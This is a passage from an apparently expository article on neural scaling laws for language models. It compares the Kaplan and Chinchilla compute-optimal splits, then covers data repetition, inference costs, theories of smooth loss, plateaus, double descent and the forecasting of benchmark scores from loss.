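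Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, checked the split in three ways. First they trained models of many sizes, each for four different lengths of time, and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Next they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each to find the size with the lowest loss. Finally they fitted the formula to all of the runs. The three methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, far below 0.73. For Gopher's budget, they estimated that the best model would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters.

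Hoffmann and colleagues first tested their predictions against Kaplan and colleagues' at a small scale. For a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, Kaplan and colleagues' law gives a best size of about 4.7 billion parameters, while the first of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods gives about 2.9 billion. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. They then trained Chinchilla, which has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, on more than four times as much text.

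| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Compute by the 6ND rule (FLOP) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four. It also beat MT-NLG, a model more than seven times its size, on nearly every test where the two could be compared.

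Some of Chinchilla's improvement over Gopher came from changes other than the new split. Chinchilla used somewhat more compute by the 6ND rule, although that accounts for well under 0.01 of loss. More importantly, DeepMind had changed the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and stored the parameters at higher precision during training. Hoffmann and colleagues tested these changes on a 680-million-parameter model, and the new setup clearly beat Gopher's. They also point out that Gopher and Chinchilla were their only two comparable runs at large scale.

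The refitted formula gives a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a difference of 0.026. On WikiText-103, a test text taken from Wikipedia, Chinchilla's measured loss was about 0.08 lower than Gopher's. The measured gap might be larger because Chinchilla had a better optimiser, because its larger training set included some of the test text (a risk that Hoffmann and colleagues raise), or because the formula understates the penalty for a model as unbalanced as Gopher. A difference in loss of a few hundredths accompanied a gain of 7.6 percentage points on MMLU. The table of budgets shows a reduction in loss of about the same size for ten times the compute, which looked negligible there.

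The refitted formula predicts that a well-balanced model could have matched Gopher's loss with half the compute. The actual saving would probably be larger, because the measured gap in loss was wider than the formula predicted.

### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues thought the cause lay in how Kaplan and colleagues had trained their models. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered the learning rate on the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model. Partway through such a run, the loss is higher than it would be at the end of a run planned to stop there, because the shorter run would already have lowered its learning rate. Measurements taken partway through therefore understated how well a model can do with less text, and Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this helped make the best model size seem to grow faster than the best amount of data. *Training Compute-Optimal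 Large Language Models* also used larger models, with more than 500 million parameters in most runs, while many of Kaplan and colleagues' runs had fewer than 100 million.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traces most of the disagreement to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding, the table in a Transformer that holds a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. This matters mainly for small models, where the embedding holds most of the parameters. One of their smallest models, with 2 layers and a width of 128, had about 0.4 million parameters without the embedding and about 7 million with it. Including the embedding changes the count by only 5 percent for their models of about 1.5 billion parameters. Between these two sizes, the parameter count grows 3,750-fold without the embedding and 224-fold with it. A law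 that uses the count without the embedding will therefore show the best model size growing much too fast as compute increases.

To test the idea, Pearce and Song started from the Chinchilla formula, in which the best model size grows as compute to the power of about 0.5. They simulated training runs for 20 models across Kaplan and colleagues' range of sizes, counted parameters without the embedding, and fitted a power law. The exponent was 0.78 with Epoch AI's constants and 0.74 with the original ones, close to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73. They also trained five real models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embedding. When they switched from one training schedule per model size to several, the exponent rose from 0.46 to 0.49, although Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation implies that it should fall. But all five models had fewer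 than 5 million parameters, so this is weak evidence about schedules at larger scales.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) copied Kaplan and colleagues' setup and reproduced a version of their law with an exponent of 0.88. They then corrected the setup one step at a time. Counting the computation in the model's last layer, which turns its internal signals into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, lowered the exponent to 0.70. Shortening the warm-up, the opening stretch of training when the learning rate rises from zero, lowered it to 0.60, and tuning the optimiser lowered it to 0.52, in line with the Chinchilla result.

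The warm-up in Kaplan and colleagues' setup lasted for about 1.6 billion tokens. At a budget of 10¹⁸ FLOP, a model of 100 million parameters trains on only about 1.7 billion tokens, so almost its whole run would be warm-up. A larger model would not finish warm-up. At small budgets, this makes large models look worse than they are, so the best size seems to grow steeply as the budget increases.

Miscounting is the largest single cause in both explanations. In Porian and colleagues' sequence, it accounts for half of the drop from 0.88 to 0.52. The explanations differ on how much the training setup matters. Porian and colleagues have stronger evidence on this point because their models were much larger than Pearce and Song's.

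The original plots showed none of this. Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding out of the parameter count because doing so gave "significantly cleaner scaling laws". Models of different depths fell onto a single line when the embedding was excluded, but onto separate lines when it was included. Excluding it also made their advice on how to divide compute between model size and data worse.

A smooth scaling curve shows that performance improves predictably when models are scaled the way the researchers scaled them, but it is not evidence that they chose a good way to scale. Videau and colleagues sorted the 404 runs of the Farseer grid by tokens per parameter and fitted a separate curve in compute for each ratio, leaving out the eight largest runs. For ratios near the best value, between 10 and 40, the forecasts for the runs left out were off by 0.8 percent on average. For badly undertrained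 models, with between 1.8 and 7 tokens per parameter, the average error was 1.3 percent. A developer committed to a wasteful ratio would therefore have seen nearly as regular a curve, and nearly as accurate a forecast, as one using compute well, while spending more than necessary.

Kaplan and colleagues' law therefore held up as a reason to spend more, since Gopher was a better model than its smaller predecessors. But it failed as a guide to dividing the compute between model size and data. Researchers could discover this only by training models at other combinations of size and data, not by extending the line further.

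### When there is not enough new text

Following the Chinchilla advice takes a great deal of text. A balanced model of 530 billion parameters, the size of MT-NLG, would need about 11 trillion tokens, or more than 30 terabytes. No collection that large exists for most languages. A developer who runs out of text can train on the same text in repeated passes, known as epochs, but the formula treats every token as new.

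Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured what repetition costs. They trained over 400 models, with up to 8.7 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens, on text that they deliberately limited. They kept the Chinchilla formula but replaced D with an effective amount of data, which is what the repeated text would be worth in new text:

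D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats, one fewer than the number of epochs. R* sets how fast repeats lose their value, and Muennighoff and colleagues' fit put it at about 15. The formula gives these values:

| Epochs | Effective data, in multiples of the unique text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 |

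Repeating training data a few times helps almost as much as adding the same amount of new text. In "Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models", an 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion. The gains shrink quickly beyond about 16 epochs, and no amount of repetition helps more than having 16 times as much unique text.

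To see what this does to a forecast, take the largest run in the table of budgets, which calls for 12.8 trillion tokens. If the laboratory has only 4 trillion unique tokens, it needs about three epochs, and the effective data is still 12.2 trillion. The loss rises by less than 0.001. If it has only 0.4 trillion, it needs 32 epochs, the effective data falls to 5.6 trillion, and the loss rises by about 0.012. That is a third of everything the last tenfold increase in compute was supposed to deliver. (The calculation assumes that R* stays at 15 for models far larger than any that Muennighoff and colleagues trained, which nobody should take for granted.)

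The best split between model size and data also changes when unique text is scarce. Muennighoff and colleagues used a similar formula to model the diminishing value of extra parameters, and found that parameters beyond what the unique text can support lose value faster than repeated text does. They concluded that extra compute should go to both parameters and epochs (passes over the text), but somewhat more to epochs. With a budget of 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP and 25 billion unique tokens, they trained one model sized by their law and another sized by the Chinchilla law. The model sized by their law had 27 percent fewer parameters and a lower loss.

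Their formula assumes that more compute never increases the loss. In the experiments, however, too many epochs or parameters sometimes raised it, and the formula badly underestimated the final loss of models trained for 44 epochs. Its predictions are therefore unreliable for a developer who has very little text and would have to repeat it many times.

When ordinary text is scarce, other kinds of text can make up part of the shortage. When Muennighoff and colleagues mixed Python code into the training text, the effect on tests of ordinary language was like having twice as many tokens.

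### When many people will use the model

The analysis so far minimises the loss for a given training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that 20 tokens per parameter is best only in that sense. A developer that plans to run the model for millions of users also has to pay for inference compute, the compute a trained model uses to answer. Inference compute depends on the model's size and hardly at all on how much text it trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues already counted Chinchilla's lower running cost among its advantages over Gopher.

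It can therefore save compute overall to train a smaller model on more text than would be best if only training compute counted. In 2023, Sardana and Frankle studied how to divide compute between training and inference. Under the refitted formula, the best model for 6 × 10²³ FLOP has 74 billion parameters and a loss of 1.97. A model half that size can reach the same loss if it trains on 3.4 trillion tokens, which takes 26 percent more training compute. Inference takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, compared with 6 for training, because it has no backward pass. The smaller model therefore saves about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP on every token in use, and makes up for its extra training compute after about 2.1 trillion tokens, only one and a half times as many as the larger model trained on.

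Halving the size again is much harder to justify. A model of 18 billion parameters would need 24 trillion tokens to reach the same loss, which takes 4.5 times the training compute of the 74-billion model. Its total compute for training and use would fall below that of the 37-billion model only after about 52 trillion tokens of use. A model below about 11 billion parameters could not reach this loss with any amount of text, because the size term alone would exceed the reducible loss of the 74-billion model.

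These break-even points are rough. A FLOP spent on answering users can cost more than one spent on training, because it is harder to keep chips fully busy when requests arrive at random, and that would favour smaller models further. Models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer also process many more tokens per question, which favours smaller models too. (A later section covers reinforcement learning, which produces those models and has its own compute budget.) However, smaller models need more text, which counts against them at a laboratory that is short of it. Repeating the text for a few epochs reduces this problem, since by Muennighoff and colleagues' formula the 24 trillion tokens could come from about 6.5 trillion unique ones.

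Meta seems to have designed its models with the cost of serving users in mind. Llama 2 70B was trained on 2 trillion tokens, or 29 per parameter, and the smallest Llama 3 model had an even higher ratio. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 took about eleven times the compute of the 8-billion version and is about nine times as large, so by the 6ND rule the two were trained on similar amounts of text. The smaller model therefore had about seven times as many tokens per parameter. The best ratio for training alone changes too slowly with compute for both models to be at it. The 8-billion model makes sense mainly because it is cheap to run.

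### How far the 20-token rule holds now

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter has held up surprisingly well. Epoch AI's refit supports it, whereas the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published for their formula imply about 70 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's size, a figure they didn't use themselves. Epoch AI also lists later studies from other companies that found size and data should grow roughly in proportion. But Li and colleagues report in their survey of scaling-law studies that published work disagrees on the best ratio of tokens to parameters. One reason is that the ratio depends on the text. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek found that better text lowers the best ratio, which makes sense if each token teaches the model more.

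Videau and colleagues raise a more serious doubt, about the formula itself. Their Skaling formula applies an exponent to the sum of the size and data terms. This doesn't affect the derivation above, because whatever minimises a sum also minimises the sum raised to a positive power. The best split keeps the same algebraic form, with tokens per parameter changing as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). But the fitted values of A, B, α and β change, and so does the best ratio. On the Farseer grid, the two formulas give ratios that differ by a factor of about ten at one power of ten of compute beyond the data, and by a factor of about a hundred at the compute of frontier models.

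Videau and colleagues checked the trend without relying on either formula, by estimating from neighbouring runs how the loss responds to model size and to data. On the Farseer grid, the best ratio fell as compute grew, with an exponent of about −0.14. The Skaling formula gave −0.11 and the Chinchilla formula gave +0.03, so the Skaling formula was more accurate there. On their own grid, however, the ratio rises with compute under the Skaling fit. They conclude that the direction depends on the data and the model design. On the original Chinchilla measurements, their fitted exponent was close to 1, at which the two formulas coincide, so their results give little reason to revise the advice that Chinchilla followed.

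Loss changes little near the best ratio, which limits the damage from some of this uncertainty. If a laboratory's ratio is wrong by a factor of ten, its model is about three times too large or too small. Under the refitted formula, this raises loss by 0.013 at 6 × 10²³ FLOP, the same as wasting 37 percent of the compute. At a factor of a hundred, the waste passes 80 percent. These penalties come from the Chinchilla formula, which Videau and colleagues found least accurate for unbalanced models. A laboratory planning a run at a hundred times its pilots' compute would do better to train a few mid-sized models on either side of its chosen ratio than to rely on a published one, because that experiment would have exposed the problem with Gopher.

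## Why pretraining loss falls smoothly, and when it does not

Extending a scaling curve past the pilot runs works only if whatever kept it smooth over the pilots still holds at the larger scale. Researchers have two main explanations for the smoothness, which differ on how much of it comes from the training text. Neither accounts for the engineering that keeps a large run on the curve. The loss can depart from the curve in several ways, some of which cause much larger forecast errors than others.

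### Many small jumps

Some of the smoothness comes from averaging over many tokens. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, measured the loss of a family of published language models on about 10 million tokens. The loss on a single token can range from almost nothing to several nats, but an average over that many tokens has a sampling error of only about 0.001. Averaging therefore makes the measurement of each model's loss precise, but it doesn't explain why loss falls smoothly as models get larger.

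Michaud and colleagues propose that predicting text breaks down into a long list of separate skills, which they call quanta. One skill might be continuing a numbered list, and another might be recalling a particular fact. A model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful skills first. They also assume that usefulness follows a power law, so that the kth skill on the list matters for a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(α+1). A model with the first n skills still does badly on the tokens that need the others, so its reducible loss is the sum of the remaining shares:

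L − L∞ ∝ Σ 1/k^(α+1), summed over k > n, which is approximately 1/(α × n^α)

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned, n, grows in proportion to model size N, and the reducible loss falls as N^(−α). Each new skill lowers the loss in a jump, but the jumps soon become tiny because the kth skill removes only about α/k of the remaining reducible loss. With α at 0.083, the tenth skill removes about 0.8 percent and the ten-thousandth about 0.0008 percent.

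Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task with 500 puzzles. Each puzzle asks whether the sum of three particular bits in a 100-bit string is odd or even, and the three bits differ from puzzle to puzzle. Some puzzles came up far more often than others, following a power law with α = 0.4. A small network's loss on any one puzzle stayed flat until the network or the training set reached a certain size, and then dropped suddenly. The average loss over all the puzzles fell along a power law, roughly as the theory predicts. So sudden drops can add up to a smooth curve, though Michaud and colleagues built the required structure into the data.

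The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues used the Pythia models, which range from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters and were all trained on about 300 billion tokens. On a few tokens the loss dropped abruptly at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes, and they interpret this pattern as many skills contributing to one prediction. They also grouped 10,000 tokens by how the smallest model's parameters would change in response to each one, assuming that similar changes indicate the same skill. Group sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.24, where the theory predicted 1.08, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they concede that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends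 the theory with a model in which networks learn skills gradually and in parallel.

The theory also predicts the exponents. If a model needs a minimum number of examples to learn each skill, the data exponent should be α/(α+1), which is always smaller than the size exponent α. Kaplan and colleagues found a larger exponent for data than for size, as did Epoch AI's refit of the Chinchilla formula, although the original Chinchilla fit did not. The theory therefore plausibly explains the shape of the curve but does not reliably predict its exponents.

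### Concepts that share space

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) starts from the way a model stores tokens. The model represents each token as a vector of m numbers, where m is the model's width. At most m of these vectors can be at right angles to each other. A vocabulary has 50,000 tokens or more and a model's width is at most a few thousand, so the vectors have to overlap, which is called superposition. When the model uses one token's vector, it also picks up a little interference from the others.

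Liu and colleagues used a small artificial model that compresses 10,240 features into between 8 and 1,024 dimensions and tries to recover them. They controlled how much the features overlapped through weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks parameters. With little overlap, the model stored the most common features and dropped the rest. Its loss was the total frequency of the dropped features, so it followed a power law only if the frequencies did, which is close to Michaud and colleagues' account. With a lot of overlap, the model stored every feature imperfectly, and the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions for all three frequency patterns they tried, with exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89.

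The reason is geometric. If there are ν vectors in m dimensions, the largest overlap between any two of them is at least

√((ν − m) / (m × (ν − 1)))

When the number of tokens ν is much larger than the width m, the minimum overlap is close to √(1/m). Interference adds to the loss in proportion to the square of the overlap, so the loss is roughly proportional to 1/m. For 50,257 tokens, doubling the width from 1,000 to 2,000 lowers the square of the minimum overlap from 0.00098 to 0.00048. The exact token frequencies hardly matter, which could explain why Hestness and colleagues found that better designs lowered the line without making it steeper.

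Liu and colleagues then measured four families of published language models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps shrank roughly as 1/m. After allowing for a floor, the loss fell as width to the power of −0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, they inferred a corresponding exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 by converting the published fit from model size to width, since model size in that family grows as width to the power of 2.52.

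Both studies include the Pythia models, but Michaud and colleagues report an exponent of 0.083 for them. Part of the difference comes from measuring against parameters instead of width. Under the Chinchilla family's relation between the two, an exponent of 0.91 for width becomes about 0.36 for parameters. The rest probably comes from the floor, which Liu and colleagues subtracted and Michaud and colleagues did not. If 0.36 is right, the grouping test should have given an exponent of 1.36, and the measured 1.24 fits that about as well as it fits the 1.08 implied by 0.083. The available data therefore cannot settle which explanation is correct, again because nobody has established the floor.

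According to The Decoder's news report *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*, the researchers expect the law to stop when a model's width equals the size of its vocabulary. Every token could then have its own direction, and the loss from interference would vanish. The formula for the minimum overlap reaches zero at that point. This limit is distant because, if size keeps growing as width to the power of 2.52, going from a width of 4,000 to 50,000 would take a model about 580 times as large. A model also has to represent concepts that are not single tokens, which could push the limit further away.

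Liu and colleagues raise the nearer limit that adding width is becoming an inefficient way to lower the loss. Developers going from 70 billion to 700 billion parameters have mostly added layers instead, and the theory doesn't cover how the loss falls with depth or with the amount of data. Forecasters therefore still depend on the measured curve for the largest models.

### What has to work

Both theories assume that training succeeds. In practice, five things have to hold up as a model grows.

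The training objective has to keep rewarding better predictions. Next-token prediction does this unusually well because the only way to lower the loss is to give the correct token a higher probability, and each token carries a lot of information. A model that only has to sort images into a few classes can do well while ignoring most of each image's content.

For loss to fall smoothly, the data must contain patterns at every level of rarity, each repeated often enough to learn. A model soon learns everything in data that are too simple, and it has nothing left to learn from mostly random data after the easy patterns. Large collections of ordinary text seem to meet this condition with little preparation.

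The architecture has to carry signals through many layers without distorting them. If each of 100 layers made the signal 10 percent larger, it would end up about 14,000 times larger, and if each made it 10 percent smaller, it would almost vanish. Network designers solved this with residual connections, which let the signal bypass each layer, and with normalisation.

The optimiser has to keep making progress throughout a long run. Plain gradient descent is poor at this for large language models. Large-scale training became practical with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. The hardware and software also have to keep thousands of chips working together without subtle errors.

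This is why earlier researchers could make networks bigger and see little benefit. The smooth curve appeared only after engineers removed the obstacles one by one, and it continues only as long as they remove the new ones that come with scale. Similarly, Lourie and colleagues saw no scaling law in their runs until they had tuned them enough.

### Unstable runs

Instability in a training run shows up first on that run's plot of loss against time. The loss falls steadily, then rises sharply within a few steps. It may come back down, which engineers call a spike, or keep climbing, which they call divergence. On the scaling plot, the run is either a point above the line or missing.

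When the loss does not fall smoothly, the usual cause is that signals inside the network, or the updates to its parameters, have grown too large. Small pilot runs can miss the problem. In a network with random weights and no correction, the size of the signals grows with the square root of the width, so a network 16 times wider has signals four times larger. A learning rate that was safe for the pilots can then be too high for the wider network.

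Engineers have good remedies for most of these failures. They normalise the signals, cap the size of each update, and save copies of the model so they can return to one from before the failure. When Meta trained its 175-billion-parameter OPT model, the loss diverged several times, and its engineers recovered by restarting from an earlier copy with a lower learning rate, which took extra time and compute.

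Software errors are harder to deal with because some of them make the loss look better. For example, a little information about later tokens can leak into the calculation that predicts them. Small models may never learn to use the leak, but a larger one can, and its loss then falls below the curve even though the model has become useless for writing text. A point well below the curve is therefore as suspect as a point above it.

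### Plateaus

A plateau is a stretch of the plot where the loss stops falling even though resources keep growing. The clearest example comes from *Scaling Wearable Foundation Models* (Narayanswamy, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They trained models at Google on minute-by-minute smartwatch and fitness tracker data from 165,000 people, including heart rate, movement and skin temperature. Each model received a five-hour window of data with 80 percent hidden and had to predict the hidden part. The table shows the error for each model size on people whose data was held back from training.

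| Hours of data | 2 million parameters | 7 million | 110 million | 328 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 50,000 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 500,000 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 3.8 million | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 6.6 million | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 40 million | | | 0.19 | |

The first three results for the 110-million-parameter model lie almost exactly on a power law, with each tenfold increase in data multiplying the error by 0.57 or 0.58. From that line, one would have forecast an error of 0.13 at 3.8 million hours and 0.08 at 40 million. The measured error was 0.19 at both sizes, and the first three points show no sign of this plateau.

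The team suggested three causes. Filling in hidden patches may be too easy a task for a larger model to help, five-hour windows may contain too little long-range structure, and minimal cleaning may have left the data with too little variety. The first is a failure of the objective and the second a failure of the data, in the sense of the previous section. Most of the 40 million hours also came from fewer than half of the people, so the extra data may have largely repeated the same patterns. Narayanswamy and colleagues report training every run for 50,000 steps of 4,096 windows each, which is about 155 passes over the 6.6 million hours and 26 passes over the 40 million. They therefore found that new data did not help at a fixed amount of training, and a longer run might have done better.

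Google's next attempt used far more data and handled missing readings directly, instead of filling them in with estimates before training. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models called SensorFM on up to 2 billion hours of data from five million people, increasing data and model size together. They report that performance kept improving and had not levelled off. This suggests that the 2024 plateau came from the earlier training recipe, not from wearable data in general. However, the largest SensorFM model has about 100 million parameters, so the study did not retest whether performance stops improving beyond that size. The two studies are also hard to compare because the SensorFM models had about 20 hours of data per parameter at each scale, while the 2024 model had 0.36 even with 40 million hours.

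Both studies used Google's wrist-worn devices. The 2026 survey *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models* leaves open whether power laws would hold across a mixture of devices worn in different places.

The fix for a plateau like this depends on its cause, and finding the cause takes new experiments. The plateau is also easy to mistake for the floor described in the first section. Narayanswamy and colleagues added a constant to their power law to fit the flattening. The resulting curve describes the data well, but it doesn't show whether the limit comes from the signal or from how they trained the models.

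### Running out of good text

For language models, the most discussed limit is the supply of text. Empirical Health's *LLM-style scaling laws hold for sensor data* claims that good public text is nearly used up, but doesn't estimate how much there is or how much developers have used. The company trains models on wearable data and argues that sensors produce new data continuously while text runs out, so it has some interest in the contrast. It also says that language models have gone well past Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens without flattening, but gives no figures for this either.

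The Chinchilla formula shows what a data shortage would look like on the plot. Suppose a laboratory has 10 trillion tokens, trains on each one once, and spends any further compute on a larger model. With Epoch AI's constants, the formula gives the following losses.

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss with unlimited text | Loss with 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.886 | 1.886 |
| 6 × 10²⁶ | 1.863 | 1.868 |
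| 6 × 10²⁷ | 1.847 | 1.860 |
| 6 × 10²⁸ | 1.837 | 1.857 |

The two curves separate gradually. The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about three quarters as much as it would with unlimited text, the second by about half as much, and the third by about a third as much. The loss cannot fall below 1.854, however large the model. The rows extend far beyond the runs used to fit the constants, so the general shape is more reliable than the exact values.

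A laboratory can delay the bend by repeating its text for a few passes, as Muennighoff and colleagues showed. It can also buy new text from specialists or generate some with existing models. The new text changes the mixture as well as the amount, so the old curve no longer applies exactly and the laboratory has to fit a new one. Unlike the wearable plateau, though, a laboratory can foresee a shortage of text, because it knows how many tokens it has and the formula includes a term for them.

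### Double descent

In the top row of the wearable table, which covers models trained on only 5,000 hours of data, error rose rather than levelling off between the model with 2 million parameters (0.50) and the one with 110 million (0.67). The next size up did slightly better, at 0.64. Each size was run only once, so these differences may be chance, but the pattern resembles a well-known one called double descent.

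With a fixed amount of data, test error can fall, rise to a peak, and then fall again as model size increases. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent in 2019, and later that year Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found it in modern deep networks. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) explains it with the example of fitting a polynomial to noisy points. With few coefficients, the polynomial is too simple to follow the true curve. As coefficients are added, it starts to follow the noise as well. When there are as many coefficients as points, only one polynomial passes through every point, and it has to swing wildly to do so. With still more coefficients, many polynomials pass through every point, and the usual training method picks the one with the smallest coefficients, which tends to be smooth.

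For the simplest version, a linear model with normally distributed inputs, statisticians have an exact formula for the error that comes from noise. With n samples and p parameters, it is p/(n − p − 1) times the noise variance when p is below n, and n/(p − n − 1) times when p is above n. For 100 samples this gives:

| Parameters | Error from noise (multiples of the noise variance) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 |
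| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

The model with 1,000 parameters has the least error from noise of any in the table, but a researcher who tested only models with 50, 90 and 98 parameters would conclude that larger models do much worse. Near the peak, adding data can also increase error, because it moves the peak towards the model's size. Nakkiran and colleagues found the same effect of adding data in deep networks.

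Penalising large parameter values lowers the peak and can remove it, as can stopping training before the model has fitted the noise. Lavie and colleagues recommend that developers of expensive models stay well past the peak, where performance hardly depends on the exact size. Language models don't fit that advice neatly. Chinchilla had 20 training tokens per parameter, which by a simple count put it short of the peak. Gopher had about one token per parameter, where a simple count would put the peak, but it was still better than its smaller predecessors. Language models seem to avoid the problem because they train on most of their text only once and have little chance to memorise its noise. The risk returns when text is scarce and a model trains on it many times, as in the runs by Muennighoff and colleagues where extra passes raised the loss.

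### Noise, bends and reversals

These departures, often all described as the curve "breaking", fall into three groups that affect a forecast differently. Noise is scatter around a trend that continues, and it comes from random seeds and from unstable runs that recover. In a bend, the loss levels off or falls more slowly than earlier points imply, as with plateaus and shortages of text. In a reversal, more resources give a worse result.

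Noise makes a forecast less certain without making it wrong on average. For the language-model law from the first section, with pilots at 1 and 100 petaflop-days and random variation of 0.02 in each, a line through the two points would typically miss by about 0.03 at 10,000 petaflop-days. With eight pilots at each size, the typical miss would fall to about 0.01. The laboratory can reduce this error by paying for more pilots.

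Only larger runs can reveal a bend that lies beyond the pilots, ideally spaced so that the last few would show the slope starting to change. More pilots of the same size only make the laboratory more confident in the wrong line. A straight line extended past a bend of this kind always predicts a lower loss than the run reaches. Knowing the cause of the bend helps a great deal, because a laboratory can include a known shortage of text in its forecast, whereas the wearable team could not have predicted its plateau from its smaller runs.

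When error rises with more compute before falling again, a forecast can get the direction of the change wrong, and a laboratory may pay more for a worse model or stop just before the error starts to fall. Such reversals are rare in pretraining on plentiful text, partly because of how researchers draw the curve. Kaplan and colleagues' line through the best result for each compute budget can flatten but never rise, because a smaller run that did better still counts. A laboratory that pays for one very large run could still end up with a worse model than a smaller run would have produced.

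A single point above the line could be noise, a bend or a reversal. When Michaud and colleagues fitted the Pythia models, the seventh and largest was off the trend, and they left it out of the fit. Training it again with a different seed would have shown whether the miss was noise. If the miss had persisted, comparing the model's loss with that of the next smaller one would have shown whether the curve had bent or reversed. Nobody is likely to pay to repeat a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a laboratory has to look for bends and reversals in mid-sized runs, where it can afford several.

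## From smooth loss to uneven benchmark scores

Nobody buys a language model for its loss. A company wants a model that writes working code or answers its customers correctly, and a laboratory planning a larger run wants to know which of these skills will improve and by how much. A scaling law for loss doesn't answer either of them directly. It predicts the average error over all the tokens in a large body of text, and only a small share of those tokens test any particular skill. Forecasting a skill takes a second step, from loss to score, and that step is much less regular than the first. (Whether a better score brings in revenue is a further question, for a later section.)

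### Two fits in a row

Researchers usually forecast a planned model's benchmark score in two steps. They first use a curve relating compute to loss to predict the model's loss. They then convert that loss into a score using a second curve, fitted to the losses and benchmark scores of existing models.

The second curve is usually S-shaped, because a weak model scores about what guessing would give and no model can score above the maximum. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, give the common logistic form:

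score = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the score from guessing, a is the difference between the ceiling and b, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint of the rise, and k sets the steepness and is negative because a lower loss gives a higher score. The example below uses an invented test with four options per question, so guessing scores 25 percent. The ceiling is 95 percent, L₀ is 1.9 and k is −10. The losses come from the language-model law in the first section.

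| Compute (petaflop-days) | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 25% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 26% |
| 100 | 2.11 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 88% |

The loss falls by a similar amount in each row, but the score barely moves at first and then gains about 30 points in one step. Errors in the forecast loss also matter most where the score rises steeply. A loss forecast that is off by 0.05 at 1,000 petaflop-days is respectable, but the score could then be anywhere from 55 to 72 percent. A laboratory whose pilots stop at 10 petaflop-days has scores of 25 and 26 percent, which give almost no indication of where the rise will start. It would have to fit the second curve to larger models, either its own earlier ones or someone else's.

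Borrowing models like this works only if two models with the same loss have the same skills. In their 2026 study of small models, Lourie and colleagues rely on evidence that this holds across changes in size, hyperparameters, architecture and vocabulary, as long as the pretraining text stays the same. When the text changes, it can fail. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compares models pretrained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama. When loss was measured on C4, both groups followed the same curve relating loss to score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. When loss was measured on a collection of computer code, the C4 models appeared far better at the same loss. On CoQA, a question-answering test, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which group looked better.

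With the data held fixed, training compute can be a good predictor of both loss and task performance. Uslu and colleagues fine-tuned their particle-physics models on two tasks and found that models pretrained with more compute had lower pretraining loss and did better on both tasks. A physicist could therefore estimate a compute budget from the performance an experiment needs. Uslu and colleagues add that this is not evidence that loss alone predicts performance on arbitrary new physics questions.

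Some researchers predict benchmark scores without first predicting loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) proposes a power law that relates training compute directly to the logarithm of accuracy, for models with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. This removes one source of error, but the forecast still depends on the score following a regular curve.

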